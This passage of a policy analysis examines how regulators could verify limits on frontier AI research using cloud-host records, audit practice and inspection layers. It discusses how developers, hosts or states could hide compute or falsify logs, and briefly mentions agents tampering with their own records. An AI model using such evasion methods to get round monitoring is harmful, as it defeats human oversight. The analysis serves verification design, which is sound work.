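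All these checks rely on the host's figure of 216 million chip-hours and on its power readings. If the host agreed to leave 5 million busy chip-hours out of both, the developer could leave them out too, and the two logs would match. The host would still have billed for those hours, so it would also have to hide the invoices.

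## Whether a provider would report against its customer: the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships

Heim and colleagues thought a host and a developer had the most reason to collude on false records when they were one company or close partners, since both profit from rapid AI progress. They cited Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, as close partners. When they wrote, in early 2024, outsiders knew roughly how much the hosts had invested but little about the terms of their contracts.

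### What the partnerships contain

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to answer questions about their partnerships. FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They anonymised some answers to protect trade secrets and took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. The terms below did not all apply to every partnership.

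The cloud providers received significant shareholdings and certain rights to a share of the developers' revenue. Some also obtained exclusive terms, a right to be consulted or potential influence through board seats. The developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending".

The hosts also gained access to technical and financial information, including data on model performance and on how much infrastructure the developers would need. Some agreements let the companies place engineers in each other's businesses. Such a host may know far more about the developer's research than it could learn from its meters and switches. It would struggle to plead ignorance under a rule like Commerce's January 2024 proposal, which treated deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. But the developer shares this information with the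 host as a partner, and could share less if the host had to pass it on.

FTC staff cited public reports that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. By the time Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, Amazon's investment had grown to about $18 billion and Google's to about $33 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, Amazon's shares were worth $161 billion and Google's $147 billion.

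| | Microsoft in OpenAI | Amazon in Anthropic | Google in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholding | About 27% (October 2025) | 14.6% (November 2026) | 13.4% (November 2026) |
| Payments to the host | $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026 | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Host's competing models | MAI | Nova | Gemini |

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the 27% figure when OpenAI restructured, along with OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI has raised more money since, so the percentage is probably lower now. But Amazon's figure understates its interest, because it also holds notes that it can exchange for shares under certain conditions. A full exchange would give it 23.6% of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) also reports that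 $15 billion remained available to Anthropic under an Amazon financing facility in June.

Neither Amazon nor Google can vote its Anthropic shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners", and a founder-owned company that controls 50.1% of the ordinary vote. Amazon and Google therefore can't order Anthropic to break or obey a limit on research, but they gain and lose with the share price as voting shareholders do.

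### Reasons to stay silent

Anthropic's value depends heavily on the kind of work a limit would restrict. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the company's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve their successors, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails. Its spending fits that reading. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A cloud provider that reported a violation might therefore be reporting the activity that accounts for most of its customer's computing.

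Amazon probably has more to lose from reporting a violation through its shares in Anthropic than through Anthropic's cloud payments. If news of a violation took an illustrative 10% off Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value, Amazon would lose about $22 billion on its shares, equal to two years of Anthropic's minimum payments. The payments are fairly safe. Sean explains that Anthropic must make up the difference if it spends less than the minimum, and that it held about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit before the listing. Anthropic would still owe Amazon the $110 billion if a violation were exposed, though it might place its next contract elsewhere.

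Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI's payments is easier to measure. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total and more than Xbox. OpenAI also buys on credit, and *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that it owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June. Microsoft would have trouble collecting that debt if a scandal cut off OpenAI's funding.

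The hosts also earn money from selling the models. Sales through cloud marketplaces, mostly those of the same three hosts, made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the hosts keep a fee.

Confidentiality clauses add a legal risk to the commercial ones. Cloud contracts generally forbid the provider from disclosing a customer's information unless the customer agrees or the law requires it. Sean reports that Anthropic can cancel its Amazon commitment only if Amazon materially breaches the contract and fails to fix it. If a court treated an unauthorised tip to a regulator as such a breach, Amazon could in principle lose what remained of the $110 billion. A legal duty to report would largely remove this risk, which is a strong argument against relying on voluntary reports.

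### Reasons to report

All three cloud providers also compete with the AI developers they host. In its final prospectus, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warned that they might put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's and learn things that help them compete.

Google bears 13.4% of any fall in Anthropic's value. As a rough comparison that leaves aside hosting income, Google would gain overall if Anthropic's customers left and more than 13.4% of the lost value went to Google's own AI business. This is plausible because Google sells Gemini to many of the same companies that buy Claude, as Lichtenberg notes. Amazon's position is less clear because its own models are only one of the products it could sell to a departing Claude customer.

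Rivalry is still an unreliable safeguard. A limit on AI research would presumably bind Google too, and if Google were breaking the limit, it would be unlikely to want inspectors to take it seriously. A host that competes with its tenant might also report too much, for example by describing ordinary retraining as a suspicious new project to slow the tenant down. A verifier should therefore ask the host for measurements and bills, not for its opinion of what the tenant is doing.

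US law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly lie to a federal agency about a material fact. A host that nobody has questioned, and that has no duty to report, can stay silent without breaking this law. If the host had to submit a signed form, the person signing would risk prison by lying on it, while most of the gain would go to shareholders.

The number of people involved also makes a lie harder to keep. To remove a large block of machines from the record, a provider would have to change allocation logs, power readings, repair tickets and invoices, which different teams keep. If 20 employees knew, and each had a 3% chance of speaking out in any year, the chance that all of them stayed quiet would be 0.97²⁰, or 54%, for one year and about 16% for three. These numbers are invented, and real employees influence each other, so one person's silence makes the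 next person's more likely. But they help explain why a provider would find it easier to withhold a judgement than to falsify records. If providers had to report only when they had reasonable suspicion, a compliance manager and a lawyer could decide between themselves that the grounds were insufficient.

Minimum commitments make billing a weaker safeguard for the record of total hours. While Anthropic's yearly use stays below the amount it has promised to pay for, Amazon loses no money if an hour goes unrecorded, and Anthropic has no reason to dispute a recorded hour it did not use. Billing protects the record again once use passes the minimum. A verifier should therefore ask for the allocation logs behind the invoices. Amazon needs these logs anyway to know which machines are free.

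### How much collusion would cost a verifier

A violation comes to light through the host only if the host's record reveals it and the host does not help to hide it. As a simple illustration:

chance of exposure = chance that the record reveals the violation × (1 − chance that the host colludes)

Nobody knows how likely a cloud provider is to collude with its customer, because US law has never required providers to report on American AI developers. All the figures in the table are assumptions. It compares a 10% chance of collusion, which might be reasonable for a provider that owns no shares in the developer, with a 60% chance, which might be reasonable for a close partner.

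| Chance that an honest record reveals the violation | Exposure if collusion is 10% likely | Exposure if collusion is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, such as thousands of machines running undeclared work | 72% | 32% |
| 50%, such as training declared as customer service | 45% | 20% |
| 5%, such as one agent using a new model too early | 4.5% | 2% |

Having the close partner as host instead of an independent company cuts the chance of exposure by more than half in every row. Better instruments can't fully make up for that. With the close partner, raising the chance of a revealing record from 50% to 90% brings the chance of exposure to only 36%, while an independent host gives 45% even when the chance of a revealing record is 50%. In the bottom row, however, the verifier would learn little even from a scrupulously honest host, so making the host more independent would do almost nothing to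 enforce a waiting period.

The formula is too optimistic in treating the two chances as unrelated, because a developer with several hosts can choose where to put the prohibited work. If one host would collude 10% of the time and another 60%, the developer would use the second, and a verifier who averaged the two would underestimate the risk of collusion. An inspection or informant with an independent 30% chance of revealing the violation would raise the total chance of exposure with the close partner in the middle row from 20% to 44%.

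### Getting the record from its keeper

An honest host's records are no use to a verifier if the developer can alter them on the way. Accountants learned this from Wirecard, a payments company in Germany's index of 30 leading shares. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days.

Wirecard had said that trustees held the money in Asian bank accounts. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years Wirecard's auditor, EY, failed to ask a bank in Singapore directly about supposed deposits of up to €1 billion. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. By 2020 the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not their customer and that the documents listing its balances were false.

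International Standard on Auditing 505 describes a better method, called external confirmation, in which a third party sends a written reply directly to the auditor. The auditor must control the process by choosing whom to ask, writing the request and sending it. By that standard, an Amazon invoice that reaches a verifier through Anthropic is still evidence from Anthropic. The verifier should ask Amazon directly for the machine-hours, dates and serial numbers, or better, read them from Amazon's billing system through an account that Anthropic cannot access.

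The verifier should also send its request through an official channel at the host and get answers from at least two departments. Both Philippine banks suspected junior employees of helping to produce the false papers, so an email from a friendly account manager would be weak evidence.

The standard also bears on Heim and colleagues' suggestion that providers report only when they suspect something. Auditors use the term "negative confirmation" for a request that the recipient answers only if something is wrong. The standard treats it as less persuasive than a request that requires an answer either way, since a recipient may not reply simply because nobody read the letter. If a host had to send its totals every month, it could not protect a tenant by staying silent.

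Direct confirmation protects against forgery by the developer but not collusion by the host. Amazon and Google have large shareholdings in Anthropic to protect, unlike the Philippine banks in the Wirecard case, which had no such stake in Wirecard. A verifier would therefore want to check their answers against those of companies with weaker ties to Anthropic, such as the electricity supplier or a landlord. Chip makers are less neutral than they were, because Nvidia and AMD, whose signatures confidential computing relies on, bought Anthropic shares in the same $26 billion private sale as Google.

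### Overseeing the hosts

Heim and colleagues proposed that governments might license large compute providers, as some countries license water and energy companies, and make the licence or access to advanced chips depend on honest reporting. Threatening to withdraw Amazon's whole licence would carry little weight, because a regulator would hesitate to shut down machines that hospitals, banks and government offices rely on. A temporary ban on buying new AI chips would hurt the provider's AI business without interrupting the services its other customers already use.

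Fines would have to be extremely large to deter lying on their own. If honesty would cost Amazon $22 billion on its Anthropic shares, and a lie had a one-in-five chance of discovery that would bring the same loss plus a fine, the fine would have to exceed $88 billion to make lying more costly on average. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped the fine for an operator's first violation at $50,000. Smaller fines can still have an effect, as the penalty against the Bank of Boston did, because a company also fears publicity and the next inspection. Personal liability for the executive who certifies the figures is probably more useful than a larger fine, because the executive doesn't own the company's $161 billion stake in Anthropic.

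Protecting whistleblowers would make it more likely that one of the 20 employees speaks up. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers, so it probably wouldn't cover a technician at a company that only rents out machines. A law could extend the protection to hosts and their contractors, and override confidentiality agreements for reports to the verifier. It could also pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them between 10% and 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million.

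Audits of the host would depend less on luck. An inspector could pick serial numbers from a chip maker's sales records, find those chips in the building, and check whether their power use and allocation history match what the host reported. Heim and colleagues also favoured a registry of advanced chips, which would make it harder for a host to leave whole rows of servers out of its reports.

The auditors need independence as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of AI developers disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period when they move between the industry and auditing, and find ways to rely less on fees from the companies they audit. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. These requirements are a useful measure of how far a host is from being independent. US rules bar an accounting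 firm from owning shares in a company it audits, whereas Amazon owns a seventh of Anthropic. The paper also cautions that it is not yet feasible for an audit to rule out serious deception by the company being audited.

Governments could instead limit the partnerships. Heim and colleagues suggested using competition law against the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it began its study, said in November 2026 that the shareholdings create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Her successors may not act on that concern. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, called the significance of the FTC report uncertain under the Trump administration.

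If the hosts were forced to sell their shares in developers, they would still collect rent and marketplace fees and would still be owed the unpaid bills. The sale would also do little to stop a developer from choosing its most accommodating host. A narrower rule could leave existing shareholdings alone but require every large AI site to have at least one record keeper, such as a separate metering company, that has no shares in the tenant and no contract that the tenant or the host could cancel.

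## Clusters that developers own: xAI, Meta and Google

A developer that owns its cluster keeps both the infrastructure record and the developer record. Its staff read the power sensors, assign the machines and name the jobs, so managers can make the two records match without asking another company. If top management ordered a violation, the chance of the host colluding would be close to 100%.

### How much frontier computing is rented

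Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates how much computing power five of the largest US developers use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates as equivalent numbers of H100 chips.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud providers |
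| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing, and together they use 2.93 million of the 6.13 million H100 equivalents, or 48%. The estimates are rough. The rented share would be 30% if both renters were at the bottom of their ranges and all three owners at the top, and 64% in the opposite case. Both extremes are unlikely, so at the end of 2025 a separate company probably held an infrastructure record for about half of these developers' computing.

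The share may well have grown since. OpenAI planned to spend roughly three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025, and SpaceX has started renting out machines it used to keep for itself.

### Colossus

SpaceX took over xAI in 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI. The parent's legal name is still Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX, *Form 10-Q*, 2026). Most of SpaceXAI's computing is at two campuses near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Before the takeover, xAI was the only major company devoted to AI development that owned most of the computing it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

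According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), that changed in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs from October, probably also equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Excluding Anthropic's part of Colossus 2, the two deals equal 40% of the 1.4 million H100 equivalents that SpaceX had in mid-2026. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of network delays and mismatched chips.

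Renting out Colossus 1 created a second record for machines that previously had only one. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' stock-market filings, which are a small example of how a second record can help. SpaceX's June prospectus described a $1.25 billion-a-month arrangement that either side could have left by early November. Anthropic's October filing contained amended terms, with a higher price and no exit before April 2027. SpaceX had not filed the amendment, so investors learned of it from Anthropic, the tenant. They have no tenant to learn from about the machines that SpaceXAI keeps for its own research.

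Even those machines do not all belong to SpaceX. It will pay about $20.2 billion to lease computing equipment from a firm run by Antonio Gracias, who sits on SpaceX's board, according to SpaceWar. A lessor would normally know which chips it owns and where they are, but a verifier should hesitate to treat this one as an outsider because of Gracias's board seat.

### Meta

Meta operates data centers on the same scale as the big cloud companies but uses them mainly for its own products. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 it owned chips equivalent to 2.3 million H100s, of which about 1.7 million were running. Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI laboratory, used about half of those. Much of the rest ran the recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

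Meta could hide research within this mixture. If it reassigned 5% of its non-laboratory chips to an undeclared project, the project would have about 41,000 H100 equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in under 90 days. Meta's buildings and chip purchases would stay the same, and its electricity bill would barely change. Workload classification might not reveal the project either. Meta's recommendation systems include large transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs at a time. An instrument that detected training would still have to distinguish a new advertising model from a new language model.

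Some of Meta's buildings have outside owners. At Hyperion, a campus under construction in Louisiana, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80% of the joint venture that owns the buildings, and Meta leases them back. But Meta manages the construction and the property for the venture, so Blue Owl probably gets most of its information about the site from Meta. That makes Blue Owl less useful to verifiers as an independent source than its 80% stake suggests.

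Meta also rents from cloud companies, including CoreWeave and Google, but they supplied only about 91,000 of its 996,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (July 2026) suggests that Meta may also become a host.

### Google

Google has a large cloud business, so it already has systems that assign machines to customers and bill for them. Its finance chief said about half of the company's AI computing went to the cloud business in 2025. But this split doesn't match the one a verifier needs, because the cloud half includes running Google's own Gemini models for business customers.

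Outsiders can estimate how many chips Google owns better than how many DeepMind, its laboratory, uses. Epoch AI estimates that Google's running chips are equivalent to between 2.6 and 4.6 million H100s, and that DeepMind's share is between 32% and 67%. Epoch AI had to infer that share from executives' remarks and from a $16.8 billion expense line that also includes legal costs and philanthropy.

The evidence for OpenAI was better. Its disclosed power capacity implied 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and reports of its spending on cloud rental implied 1.64 million. The two methods differed by about a third for the previous year, and both sets of figures may come from inside OpenAI. But analysts can at least compare a renter's bills with other evidence. DeepMind has no such bills because it uses Google's machines and pays no outside company for them.

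| | Colossus | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | SpaceX, with outside investors in some sites | Mostly Meta; Blue Owl's funds hold 80% of Hyperion's | Mostly Google |
| Chips | Mostly SpaceX; some leased | Meta, apart from what it rents | Google, which designs about three-quarters of them |
| Power | City utility, plus gas turbines | Utilities, such as Entergy in Louisiana | Utilities and contracted power plants |
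| Network between servers | SpaceX | Meta | Google |

### What outsiders' records can show

An electricity company has no stake in its customer's research and wants to bill for every kilowatt-hour. A verifier could learn from its records roughly how large a site is, when it started up and whether it runs at full load. But utilities commonly bill large customers from readings taken about every 15 minutes, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham's method for detecting training requires at least two readings a second.

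The utility can measure only part of the power that Colossus uses. *SpaceX*, an investor's commentary (Heffernan 2026), covers the company's gas-fired plant in nearby Southaven and its Megapack batteries. A verifier could ask the gas supplier for its meter readings, but they would give only a rough estimate of the number of accelerators running, because turbines vary in efficiency. If the gas burned releases 300 megawatts of heat, turbines that turn 33% of it into electricity could supply about 50,000 busy accelerators at 2 kilowatts each, while turbines that reach 40% could supply 60,000. The batteries absorb the rapid swings in demand that training produces, which protects the grid but also removes much of the pattern that an outside meter would need to detect.

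Chip makers know how many accelerators they delivered, though the direct buyer is sometimes a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running, because installation takes months. A verifier who compared deliveries with working machines would have found a gap of about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and installation delays might explain all of it. For the chips Google designs with Broadcom, the delivery records would come from Broadcom and the factories.

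Lenders and lessors probably keep serial numbers, since they want to know that the machines they finance exist. Maintenance contractors have the dates and part numbers of repairs, which a verifier could use to check a claim that 20,000 accelerators were out of service in March.

Such records could support a cap on how many chips a company runs, but they are far less useful for the subtraction method, because an owner can leave much of its capacity idle. 李's *从拒绝到加码*, a Chinese article that relays reporting by The Information, puts utilisation at Colossus below 40% in 2025. If that figure means the share of chips in use, more than half the site's chips were idle, and only xAI's own logs could have shown which ones. The proposed 70/25 rule would be even harder to check, because no utility or lender knows which group inside the company had which machines.

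### Anthropic and OpenAI move closer to ownership

Verifiers could lose some of the cloud hosts' records on OpenAI and Anthropic even if neither developer buys any buildings. Under a new approach called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips directly and puts them in dedicated buildings that other companies operate for it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The first of these buildings opened in 2026. Forlini reports that rent under the program comes to $125.2 billion over five years. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that its funds and Singapore's GIC will own and that will build data centers to lease to Anthropic. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes Anthropic's early talks over up to another gigawatt, as part of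 an effort to rely less on cloud providers.

OpenAI seems to be going the same way, though the evidence is thinner. Investment analysts at 22V Research (2026) wrote that it was pursuing similar strategies.

Anthropic remains a tenant under these leases, but it controls more of the stack. A cloud provider logs which customer had which machine, but the operator of a building with one tenant doesn't need to. The operator can still record power and faults, but it works for Anthropic, which could ask it to keep fewer records. A log that a contractor writes to the developer's specification isn't independent under the earlier definition.

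Under the new leases, more than one company knows some simple facts about a cluster. One company owns the building, another may own the chips, and a third may supply the power. Anthropic would need help from several of them to leave 10,000 accelerators out of the inventory, but it could mislabel an experiment without help from any of them.

### Separating duties inside one company

Banks try to keep traders from recording and settling their own deals. Barings let Nick Leeson settle his own trades in Singapore, and he hid losses that reached £827 million and destroyed the bank in 1995. An AI developer could apply the same principle by putting its machine logs under the control of an infrastructure team that reports to the board's audit committee. Research staff and their agents could read the logs but not alter them.

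This would protect against a research group that hides a project from its own managers, and against agents that tamper with their records. It offers little protection against a chief executive who can replace the heads of both teams. Sending the verifier a daily hash of the logs would help somewhat, because management would have to falsify each log on the day it was made.

SpaceX may already keep better internal records than it did a year ago, for commercial reasons. 李 reports that xAI's systems originally could not keep different customers or projects safely apart on shared machines, and that the company fixed this so it could rent the machines out. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Elon Musk told engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs, since other companies would pay billions for the capacity. To catch waste, SpaceX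 has to know which team used which chips.

A law could require this kind of record by making owners treat internal use like a customer's. DeepMind, for example, would order machines through accounts like those of Google's cloud customers, and Google would have to keep the allocation logs and invoices for as long as it keeps those customers' records. The five largest owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a regulator could cover most of it by supervising five companies.

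US electricity regulation has tried something similar. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered utilities that owned power lines to use them for their own wholesale sales on the same terms as their competitors, and to separate the staff who ran the lines from the staff who sold the power. Rival sellers had an incentive to complain about favouritism, and complaints continued. Three years later the commission was encouraging utilities to hand control of their lines to independent operators. Fewer outsiders would be in a position to complain about breaches of a limit on AI research, because a cloud customer can tell that it received too few machines but not what DeepMind did with the others.

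Internal invoices are also weaker evidence than invoices between separate companies. If Google's cloud division undercharged DeepMind by a million chip-hours, Alphabet as a whole would lose nothing. Competition for chips between divisions may be the best protection. Meta's advertising engineers would notice if 41,000 H100 equivalents went missing, even if no outsider could.

They would also need to know whom to tell and feel safe doing so. SB 53 would not protect most advertising engineers and data-center technicians, because it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

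Inspections are in one respect simpler to arrange at a cluster the developer owns, because the owner can open the building, the allocation system and the job queue to an inspector on its own authority. At a rented site, the host may have promised confidentiality to its tenant and other customers. An inspector at an owned cluster could trace one accelerator from its serial number to the code it ran on a given day, and no cloud host could provide that access alone. It is difficult, however, to know whether the owner has shown every machine and every log.

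### The custody rule after Madoff

Financial regulators have dealt before with a company that keeps both records. Bernard Madoff managed his clients' money, and his own firm held it. The firm sent clients statements listing shares it had never bought, and when the fraud collapsed in December 2008, those statements showed balances of about $65 billion. In 2006, investigators from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had asked for his account number at the central depository that holds most US shares for brokers. Madoff later told the SEC's inspector general that he had expected to be caught at once and was astonished when nobody followed up.

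The SEC tightened its custody rule in December 2009. Investment advisers with custody of clients' assets generally have to let an independent accountant verify those assets once a year, on an unannounced date that the accountant chooses. If the adviser or a related company physically holds the assets, the accountant must also be one that the national audit regulator inspects, and the adviser must obtain a yearly report on the custodian's internal controls. For that report, the accountant must also check the holdings against the records of a custodian outside the group. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy during a surprise examination must tell the SEC within one business day.

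The SEC let one group both advise clients and hold their assets, but required closer examination of groups that did. A regulator could take the same approach to AI, treating DeepMind as the adviser and Google's infrastructure staff as the related custodian. Google could keep its clusters but would face surprise examinations that a developer with an independent host might avoid. The SEC waives the surprise examination if the related custodian is operationally independent of the adviser, which requires, among other things, that their staff share neither premises nor supervisors. Google's cloud division and DeepMind would probably fail that test, because the heads of both report to the same chief executive.

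The strongest part of the SEC's rule is the check against an outside custodian, and the comparison is weakest there because computing has no central depository. Chip makers and utilities can help confirm that the machines exist, as the depository could have done for Madoff's shares, but nobody outside the company has a list of who used the machines.

An examiner's success would also depend more on timing. Madoff's shares were missing every day, so an accountant who asked the depository on any date would have caught him, but a prohibited experiment can finish before the examiner arrives. If the experiment ran for 30 days, one visit on a random day of the year would have an 8% chance of falling during it, and four independent visits would have a 29% chance that at least one did.

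Surprise examinations of AI clusters would therefore have to cover past as well as current use. An examiner could arrive unannounced, pick several dates from the previous year and ask the infrastructure staff for the allocation logs before anyone had time to rewrite them. The examiner could check the logs against the hashes sent at the time and against the power company's readings. These checks would have a reasonable chance of finding a large block of machines that the company had recorded as idle while they were running. If the company had instead recorded the machines as training an advertising model, the examiner would have to find the code they had run.

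## When the verifier is a foreign state

Surprise examinations, fines for false reports and protection for whistleblowers depend on a government that wants to find violations. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI research, each would have to check companies that answer to the other government, which might have ordered a violation. A cloud provider's records would add much less to a developer's records, because one state could direct both companies.

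### One government over both companies

Governments already give technology companies secret orders. In 2008 the US government threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day for resisting a demand for users' communications, and the public learned of the threat only in 2014. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work and keep it secret. A state that considered AI research vital to its security might also demand false records of computing, though neither example involves such a demand.

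The earlier estimate of a 10% chance that an independent host would collude assumed that the host decided for itself. Under state direction, the chance could approach 100% for every host in the country at once. Having several hosts would no longer help a foreign verifier, because two records are independent for its purposes only if no single government can dictate both. If Amazon and Google both reported that 40 terabytes had passed between them, the verifier would have to consider that one official had supplied both figures. The landlord's meter readings and the utility's bills would have the same problem.

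A few records would still meet that test. If a Chinese developer rented machines in Malaysia from an American company, that company would answer to a different government. Nvidia's delivery records for chips exported to China are also outside Beijing's control. But a state planning a violation would presumably use machines at home. China would also find few such records about American developers, because their main hosts are American.

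### Six layers that do not rely on the host

Baker and colleagues planned for a government that organises collusion among all the chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users. They describe six ways of checking, which they call layers. A complete layer would have to confirm declared work and rule out undeclared work, including work in hidden data centers. A violator needs to get past only the weakest of these checks, so perfect accounting at known sites is little use if a state can hide another site.

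| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved system software and sign records of the code and data they use | The designer or factory could add a back door, and researchers have repeatedly broken existing features |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Tapping every link would require new hardware next to the chips |
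| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use and similar signals, and secured computers rerun samples of the declared work | Estimates of how much computing took place are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations privately | A state could restrict the project to a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Employees could agree on a false story |
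| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

None of these layers depends on an honest cloud provider. The taps and sensors would be separate devices that both sides had inspected, and the verifier would take some apart at random to look for tampering. For whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the state being checked to send employees regularly to an office that the verifier secures. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so its length wouldn't reveal who had reported something.

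The three layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. They work best when a violation involves many people, as large AI projects have. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues expect these layers to weaken as AI systems take over more of the work. A secret research program run mostly by agents might need only a few managers and the technicians who maintain the machines.

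Those technicians are one reason to keep the provider's records as a supplement. Inspectors could ask the technicians about specific repairs and compare their answers with the log, so a state that falsified the log would have to tell more people about it.

The billing records could also show where to look. The chip-hour is the industry's standard billing unit, and Baker and colleagues would use it, among other units, to account for computing with sensors. If the verifier's own meters showed 216 million chip-hours of activity and the host had billed for 200 million, the difference would need an explanation, whoever had caused it.

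Another use is working out who is to blame for a violation. A company might break an international limit without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues reason that a provider or a government should normally notice a violation on its own machines or territory before a foreign verifier does. Prompt reporting therefore suggests that it was not involved, while silence suggests that it was. Silence suggests involvement only if the provider could have seen the violation, as it could if thousands of machines were doing undeclared work.

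### Experiments too small to notice

A ban on particular kinds of AI research would be harder to verify than a limit on large-scale computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms that could help. Eight concern secret projects, twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves to the verifier, five concern declared chips, and three are meant to stop capable models and methods from being developed or spreading.

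For declared chips, inspectors could:

- review training code for new methods
- review training data for prohibited improvements
- scan the prompts and answers of running models for signs of research
- classify jobs from signals such as power draw
- allow the chips to run only approved models

A host already has some of the data for classifying jobs. The other four mechanisms need the developer's code, data or models.

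Declared organisations would keep an auditable record of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and hand over the parts that inspectors requested. Scher considers record keeping easier to introduce than resident auditors but weaker as evidence, and ranks it tenth of the twelve methods for declared organisations.

The main difficulty is that some research needs little computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which Scher cites, covers 36 improvements to training methods used in the openly released models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the improvements would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with about 10²¹ operations in total. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 at 34% utilisation could perform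 that many in about 33 hours.

The cluster in the earlier reconciliation had 100,000 H100s and performed about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at the same utilisation. One experiment of 10²¹ operations is therefore a tiny part of its output:

10²¹ ÷ (2.6 × 10²⁶) ≈ 1 ÷ 260,000

The experiment would take about 830 chip-hours, out of the 216 million on the host's bill. If a verifier accounted for 95% of the total, the remaining 5% would be enough for about 13,000 experiments of that size. Power readings for the whole site would not help much, because eight busy accelerators draw about 16 kilowatts (2 kilowatts each), while the site draws about 200 megawatts.

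Barnett counted only experiments reported in papers, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests on large models. The study also covers only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Among improvements that needed significant computing, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, or one part in 260 of the cluster's output. That is still less than a tenth of a 5% allowance.

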